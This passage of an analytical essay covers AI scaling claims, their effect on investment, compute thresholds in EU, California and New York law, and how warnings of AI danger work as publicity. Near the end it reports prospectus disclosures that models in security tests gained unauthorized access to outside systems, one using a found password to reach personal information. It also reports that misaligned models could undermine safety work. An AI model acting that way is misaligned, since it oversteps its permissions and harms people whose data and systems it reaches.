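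None of these studies of shares or start-ups isolates the effect of a claim about parameters or training compute. Most developers that made such claims were private companies without a daily share price, and both Li and Wen and Guo deliberately left out technology companies. Their work suggests that investors may pay a small, temporary premium for AI talk they can't yet check, especially just before a share sale. Economists could now use Musk's announcements to test whether a parameter count earns such a premium, because SpaceX's shares have traded publicly since June 2026.

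### How promises become obligations

A claim about scale can affect investment over many years without causing a visible jump in any share price. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) introduced a body of research on how this happens. Researchers in this field argue that a promise about technology changes what people do. It attracts money and staff, and those who took the money then have to deliver. Competitors who doubt the promise still have to prepare in case it comes true.

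Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, argue that promises matter most before a technology has proved useful, when its backers need to keep investment coming. OpenAI was in this position in 2018 and 2019, when it had no major product and told investors that progress would take billions of dollars of computing. Microsoft then invested $1 billion. OpenAI then had to show results from larger models, and other laboratories had to decide whether they could risk not building them.

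Cloud companies now face a similar obligation. According to *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), their spending on AI is partly defensive, because a company that doesn't invest may lose business customers and partnerships with AI developers. The paper gives a simple condition for the investment to pay off:

annual AI revenue ≥ CapEx/L + Opex + rK

A data center's owner needs enough revenue each year to cover running costs, the cost of the equipment spread over its life, and the annual cost of the capital tied up. OpenAI's $1.4 trillion plan implies a cost of $47 billion for a one-gigawatt data center. Assuming capital costs 10 percent a year, the owner initially needs $14.1 billion of revenue a year before running costs if the equipment lasts five years, and $20.4 billion if it lasts three.

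An owner who has to pay for a data center has a strong reason to want developers to keep training and running large models. This doesn't show that the belief in larger models is wrong, because people would also have built the data centers if the belief were correct and everyone had judged it calmly on the evidence.

### Is the preference for size self-reinforcing?

Varoquaux and colleagues argue that AI researchers' preference for large models partly sustains itself. A few standard tests determine which model counts as the best, and large models have tended to score highest on them. High scores help researchers get prizes, jobs and funding. Reviewers then ask for large-scale experiments, which most university laboratories can't afford without help from industry. Research on small models becomes harder to publish, so fewer results appear that could challenge the preference.

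They also argue that many useful tasks don't need a large model. One study of epilepsy patients found that a simple statistical method predicted the outcome of surgery as well as deep learning did. A robot that could serve dishes and do other household jobs used a 2016 image-recognition design with 11 million parameters. They show that scores on a range of tests, from medical imaging to language, level off as models grow. They cite evidence that models of similar size differ as much as models of different sizes do.

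These examples show that a hospital or robot maker may be wasting money on a large model, but not that a small model could replace a general-purpose chatbot. Test scores also level off partly because they can't exceed 100 percent. The account of reviewers and funding is plausible but rests mostly on examples. Varoquaux and colleagues accept that scale has improved results on many tasks, but object to how much attention it gets compared with other research.

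*A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) draws on their criticism to recommend that researchers compare every large model with simpler alternatives and report its compute, energy and memory use.

The main reply is that researchers have measured real gains from scale, as in the GPT-3 and Chinchilla experiments. Larger models have also done better at practical tasks, such as predicting share price movements from news headlines, where Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) found that accuracy generally rose with model size.

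Each further gain costs more than the last, though. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use a formula based on the Chinchilla results:

L = 1070 × C⁻⁰·¹⁵⁵ + 1.7

L is again prediction error, C is training compute, and 1.7 is the error that always remains.

| Training compute | Predicted error | Improvement from ten times more compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.904 | – |
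| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.843 | 0.061 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.800 | 0.043 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.770 | 0.030 |

One paper concludes that developers with small budgets will eventually come close to the leaders, because everyone benefits from better chips and methods while the leaders' extra spending brings smaller and smaller gains. The leaders' advantage over a developer with a fixed budget peaks after a little more than three years using the paper's figures, or after about ten years using the older scaling formula of Kaplan and colleagues.

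The argument assumes that models learn only to predict a fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that the argument may fail for reinforcement learning and for training on model-generated text, both of which developers now use heavily. A small drop in prediction error can also give a model a valuable new ability.

Leading models improved greatly again in 2026, while Anthropic's spending on compute continued to grow about fourfold a year. Critics who expected scaling to stop improving models have to explain that progress, but it is unclear how much of it came from scale, because developers were also improving their methods. Secrecy makes the question harder to answer. When Gundlach and colleagues tried to check their theory against real models, they had no training compute figures, so they used parameter counts, which were available only for open models. The results were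 inconclusive.

### The 2025 debate about a stall

In late 2024, news outlets began to say that scaling was dead because larger pre-training runs no longer improved models enough. Two OpenAI releases in 2025 seemed to confirm this. GPT-4.5, a very large model released in February, disappointed many people. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believes OpenAI thought it was worse at programming than a smaller Anthropic model. GPT-5 followed that summer. Each earlier generation had used roughly 100 times more compute than the one before, which would have put GPT-5 at about 10²⁷ FLOP, but Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5's pre-training used less compute than GPT-4.5's.

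Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes the absence of very large AI models largely to a shortage of chips. Josh You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000. At the speed Meta achieved with Llama 3.1 405B, such a run would take 200,000 H100s about 145 days and cost $1.4 billion if each chip rents for $2 an hour. OpenAI also needed its chips for customers and experiments, and You said that tying up half of them for three months "would be pretty irresponsible".

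Developers also could not have kept up the earlier pace. Using 100 times more compute every two years requires ten times more capacity each year, and new data centers take time to build. Even a hundredfold increase every three years requires capacity to grow almost fivefold a year. Meanwhile, developers had found that training a finished model to reason step by step brought comparable gains, for a time, at a tiny fraction of the cost. A company under pressure to release something by the summer therefore had good reason to choose this method.

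A chip shortage can't explain why GPT-4.5 disappointed, since OpenAI did train it. The same applies to Grok 4. According to Transformer, xAI pre-trained it on more data than any earlier model, but it wasn't markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Larger pre-training runs were hard to carry out, and they were probably also improving models less than people had expected.

Some defenders of scaling, including former OpenAI researchers Bob McGrew and Rohan Pandey, had ties to the companies that depend on it. The article's author discloses that their partner works at Google DeepMind and that they copy-edited the Epoch AI update that was a main source.

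Companies kept up their spending during the debate. Microsoft planned to invest $80 billion in data centers in 2025, and Alphabet raised its planned capital spending to $85 billion. But the expectation changed from a much larger pre-training run in each generation to more computing overall, including for reasoning and experiments. Companies that had already committed the money had an obvious interest in this new expectation.

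If the explanation from chip supply is right, very large runs should return once the new data centers open. Josh You didn't expect another run of 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027, and Epoch AI's researchers expected GPT-6 to use more pre-training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6, but it doesn't normally publish training compute, so outsiders need another estimate to find out whether the researchers were right.

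## Effects on the safety debate and on compute-based law

Laws in the European Union, California and New York now impose extra duties on developers whose training compute passes a set amount. Outsiders can't say how much compute went into GPT-6. Regulators can demand information that outside analysts have to estimate, but they still start from the developer's own count.

### Three laws, two thresholds

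The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. According to the European Commission, a developer whose model passes it must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and misuse. The developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that a model will reach it. Companies can often tell before training starts because they reserve chips for large runs well in advance, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The notice must include the estimated compute and the method behind the estimate, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

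In the same notice, a developer can argue that its model isn't as capable as the most advanced ones and should be exempt from the extra duties. That argument is awkward for a company that advertises the opposite. The Commission can also apply these duties to a model below the threshold by designating it as being as capable as the leading ones.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A training run of that size costs about $140 million at $2 per GPU-hour and the speed Meta achieved with Llama 3.1 405B. Developers of such models must publish a report on each new one and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, uses the same 10²⁶ threshold and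 takes effect in January 2027.

In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed a stricter bill with the same compute threshold. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. Better training methods strengthen his objection. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months. If that is right, developers can match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using a tenth of the compute a little over two years later.

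More models pass any fixed compute threshold over time. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 (about 10 in its slower scenario and 80 in its faster one) and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Regulators could keep the number manageable by raising the threshold, but they would then exempt models more capable than those the law first covered.

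### What the EU's regulators can see

The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, includes a Model Documentation Form that covers much of the information leading developers withhold from the public. The precision of the figures depends on who receives them.

| Figure | The Commission's AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
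| Total parameters | Two significant figures | One of eight ranges | One of eight ranges |
| Amount of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | – |
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | – |
| Training time | Days and chip-days | One of four ranges | – |
| Energy used in training | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | – |

Companies that build on a model should receive their column of the form without having to ask. The AI Office must request the figures in its column and state a legal basis and purpose, and officials must keep them confidential. Google objected to the Transparency Index because of what rivals could learn. The form's restrictions remove most of that concern, so a developer that still resists probably has some other reason.

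The form's highest range for total parameters is "more than 1 trillion", so a company choosing between Kimi K2 and a 6-trillion-parameter Grok 5 would see the same entry for both. The form has no entry for active parameters, but the AI Office could estimate them from the compute and the number of tokens. National authorities couldn't do this with any accuracy, because they get compute only to the nearest power of ten or so.

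Meta refused to sign the code. Developers that don't sign must still document their computing resources and energy use and give the AI Office the documents on request. California doesn't require developers to report their training compute, so each developer works out for itself whether SB 53 applies.

### Why a low count pays

A compute threshold gives developers just above it a reason to count less of their compute. Pre-training for DeepSeek's V4-Pro comes to 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual formula, so later training worth only about 3 percent of that would push it over the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Post-training took just 0.2 percent of DeepSeek-V3's GPU-hours, but the work on R1 took about 5 percent as many GPU-hours as training V3. V4-Pro could therefore fall on either side of the threshold, depending on how much reasoning training it received and whether DeepSeek generated private training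 text for it.

Developers of free, open-source models have more to lose by crossing the threshold. Below it, they are exempt from preparing technical documents for regulators and for companies that use the model. If they cross it, they lose those exemptions and also take on the duties for systemic risk.

Jurisdictions also differ on which compute a developer must count. California's definition includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, but doesn't mention the compute used to generate training text. The EU counts some of that compute, so the same model can have a different total under each law.

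In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a company could retrain Llama with more compute than the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for a new high-risk model and still stay under the limit. If the company can't find out or estimate the original compute of a model above the threshold, the Commission's guidelines set the limit at a third of 10²⁵, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a developer that keeps its compute secret can lower the limit for its customers.

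Companies far above a threshold have much less to gain from undercounting their compute. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 3 took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so xAI would have to leave out 98 percent of the compute to get under the European Union's threshold, and no accounting choice would remove that much. The temptation is greatest for developers within about a factor of two of a threshold, who usually don't have the most advanced models.

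The EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for violations that include giving the Commission incorrect or misleading information, such as a false compute count. For OpenAI, 3 percent of 2025 revenue would be about $390 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but a developer that wrongly decided it was below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations would mainly be liable for the duties it had skipped.

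The Commission gained the power to impose these fines on August 2, 2026, so by early December 2026 the EU's system had been fully enforceable for newer models for only four months. It was not yet fully enforceable for models that were on the European market before August 2025, which developers have until August 2027 to bring into compliance.

### Counting models from outside

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that it thought took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. It sorted them by how strong the evidence was.

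| Epoch AI's label | Models | Usual basis |
|---|---|---|
| High precision | 9 | Parameter count and amount of training data |
| Low precision | 14 | Hardware, cost or test scores |
| Speculative | 10 | Comparison with other models and the developer's resources |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the 33 models, and none of those 19 has a high-precision estimate. For eight models, Epoch AI gave no numerical estimate, only a judgment that they were probably above the compute threshold. Even a "high-precision" estimate can rely on information from the developer. The one for Grok-2 draws on statements by xAI and Musk.

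Epoch AI found another 22 models that were probably below the threshold but might not be. To check its test-score method, it applied the method to models whose compute was public, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size can put a model in the wrong legal category. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which is below the threshold, but the method's estimate was 1.5 × 10²⁵, which is above it.

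When a developer doesn't disclose one model's training compute, estimates for other models can also become uncertain. Inflection AI said that Inflection-2.5 used 40 percent of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. But Epoch AI listed Inflection-2.5 at 10²⁵ FLOP because its weaker predecessor had used that much.

The same problem occurs at the American threshold. Epoch AI estimated GPT-4.5's training compute at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would leave the model outside SB 53's definition. If the true figure is 2.2 times higher, the definition covers it. Journalists and campaigners checking whether a developer is obeying a compute-based law often can't establish that the law applies.

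### Danger as advertising

Developers also imply that their models are powerful when they warn of the dangers. A company that says its next system could endanger humanity is telling investors that it expects to build something extraordinary. It may also win support for rules that large companies can afford to follow more easily than small ones, and gain a respectable reason for secrecy.

In his 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong*, Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, used the term "criti-hype" for a related habit, in which critics accept a company's inflated claims about its product and turn them into warnings instead of asking whether the product works. He was mostly criticizing academics and journalists. A chief executive who warns about the company's own models has more to gain than they do.

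In *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* (2023), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that talk of speculative dangers exaggerates what AI systems can do, distracts from present harms and helps the companies it is supposed to restrain. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna go further. They see predictions that AI will save humanity and predictions that it will destroy humanity as two versions of the same sales pitch, because both assume that the technology is immensely powerful and inevitable.

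OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 is the standard early example. In February it announced a language model with 1.5 billion parameters but published only a much smaller version, citing concerns about malicious uses such as fake news and spam. The press called the model too dangerous to release, and some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

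By then two graduate students at Brown University had built their own version with about $50,000 of cloud computing. In a survey by OpenAI's partners at Cornell, readers found the largest model's text only slightly more credible than that of the previous model, which was half the size (6.91 versus 6.72 out of 10). Holding back the largest model for the last few months probably prevented little harm.

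OpenAI benefited from the attention. It made the announcement a month before setting up its capped-profit company and five months before Microsoft's investment. But its leaders' concern predated the launch. Sutskever had argued privately for less openness three years earlier, and in its 2018 charter OpenAI said it expected safety concerns to reduce what it published. The lack of misuse doesn't show that caution was pointless, since nobody could be sure in February that there would be none.

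OpenAI published GPT-2's size but withheld the model, citing safety. It cited safety again when it withheld GPT-4's size while selling access to the model. The safety argument was stronger for withholding GPT-2 than for withholding GPT-4's size.

### Warnings from people with less to sell

A company's warning about AI can be true even if the company profits from it. Evidence from people who don't sell AI is more useful than evidence of a profit motive. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that its testers had found ways around the safeguards of every system they examined. AI Impacts led a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, in which the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. Some of those researchers worked for developers, and the survey measured their opinions rather than the danger itself,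 but the worry clearly extends well beyond companies' marketing.

Some people who warn about AI's risks have also given up jobs at AI companies. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in 2023 to talk freely about the risks. In September 2026 a researcher quit Anthropic and warned that leading laboratories were "gambling with our lives", while a colleague put the odds of extinction from AI above 10 percent, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). The researcher left about ten weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, which an advertising strategy doesn't explain very well.

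Companies' sacrifices are harder to interpret. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that the dispute could damage its reputation and make customers hesitate, however the courts rule. This is good evidence that Anthropic will accept losing business over some of its principles. It is weaker evidence about its extinction warnings, because the dispute was over particular uses of its existing models.

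General warnings have usually hurt Anthropic much less. The State of AI, a little-known website, argues that for five years existential risk was an "unusually cheap" subject for the company, and that it set Anthropic apart from competitors and attracted staff. Such a warning is close to what economists call cheap talk. It is more credible when the company accepts a specific loss because of it, such as a delayed release.

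### Safety arguments with missing numbers

In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4 without disclosing its size. That same month, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable.

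The 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" asked laboratories to pause training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", but nobody outside OpenAI and its partners knew how much compute GPT-4 had taken. Another laboratory couldn't tell whether its planned run was larger, and an inspector couldn't have checked. If "more powerful" meant more capable, a laboratory still couldn't have known beforehand whether a run was covered, because a developer learns a model's capabilities only by training it. The EU's compute threshold may have other flaws, but it avoids this problem because it is a fixed number.

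No leading developer announced a pause in response to the March 2023 open letter, which asked labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk signed the letter, having incorporated xAI earlier that month. By Epoch AI's later estimates, GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and xAI's Grok 3 took about 22 times as much. Critics can reasonably say that Musk warned about a race while entering it, though he may have believed that AI would be safer if he led the race than if his rivals did.

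Forecasts of AI progress also rely on incomplete compute data. Of 70 notable base models from 2023 in Epoch AI's data, only 44 had a compute figure, and many such figures are estimates. Estimating compute from test scores makes it harder to measure how much scores improve with compute, because the estimates already assume some relationship between the two. This method also overestimates compute when a developer gets higher scores by finding a better training method.

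Governments can slow AI improvement by limiting chips and large training runs if scale causes most of that improvement. If better methods cause most of it, those limits will work less well and for a shorter time. Outsiders can't tell which is the case without developers' own figures.

Environmental researchers need even more information than forecasters. Training Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU-hours, and at the H100's rated 700 watts the chips would have used about 22 gigawatt-hours. If Meta had published only its total of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a researcher who applied the energy use per operation that AI21 reported for Jurassic-2 would have estimated 36 to 48 gigawatt-hours. The two companies used different chips and may have counted different equipment. For a closed model, the researcher would have to guess the compute too, and the two errors could multiply.

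### Danger in two prospectuses

In 2026, SpaceX and Anthropic both had to tell investors what could go wrong with their AI. Weeks before SpaceX published its prospectus, former OpenAI employees warned investors in an open letter about "unpriced risks" from xAI's poor safety record, according to an article on the advocacy group Encode's website. Guidelight AI Standards, a new nonprofit that two of them had founded to improve developers' safety practices, co-wrote the letter.

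SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1* (2026) promised investors much larger models but described the dangers of AI mainly as legal and commercial problems. It warned about deepfakes, hallucinations, cyberattacks, copyright claims, and investigations into sexualized images made with SpaceX's products. It listed the AI laws of the EU, California and New York as possible costs. Its risk factor on harmful AI output treated wider danger partly as a matter of public opinion, warning that governments might restrict AI if people perceived it as "significantly disruptive to society".

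Critics who worry about catastrophe can fairly call SpaceX's discussion of AI risks thin, especially since Musk has often said that AI might destroy humanity. But the harms it describes are largely the present ones that Bender and Hanna want companies to discuss. SpaceX had a practical reason to be specific about them, because it was already facing lawsuits and inquiries.

Four days after trading began, the shareholder group SOC Investment Group complained to the SEC about a different omission. It said SpaceX hadn't mentioned the departure of xAI's co-founders after the February merger, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). Investors would have wanted to know about the departures when judging whether xAI could build larger models, or build them safely.

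Anthropic was far more explicit, writing that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledging that some of its staff shared the concern. It warned that its models increasingly write its code and do its safety research, so a misaligned model (one whose behavior departs from what its developers intend) could undermine that work. It also told investors that the insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic accident.

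Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Some described past incidents in which four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. One of the models used a password it had found to gain administrator access and reach someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own. It also admitted that capabilities might "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures.

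Mills called these the wildest risk factors in the history of public offerings. Mowshowitz read the same document and thought Anthropic had played the danger down "quite a lot". In his view, it mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated controlling its models as a fairly ordinary problem and tried to sound like a normal company. He also noted that Anthropic's core plan was to have AI improve AI, and that it expected to lose to competitors if the plan failed.

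Mills judged Anthropic against other companies going public, while Mowshowitz judged it against the views of people who take the risk of extinction seriously, including its own chief executive, Amodei. Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. The warnings that Mills and Nolan quote use only the word "could" for such risks, which an investor would not take to mean a one-in-ten chance.

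The State of AI expected the prospectus to test Anthropic's sincerity better than its earlier statements had, because the company would be legally liable for what it disclosed. That holds for important omissions, but a warning in a prospectus also protects the company, because shareholders can hardly sue over a danger it described to them in advance. Anthropic's lawyers would therefore have had reason to include extinction even if nobody at the company believed in it. The warnings didn't stop investors from paying more than the expected price range for the shares, perhaps because they took the danger as a sign of valuable technology, or because few of them read the 94 pages of risk factors.
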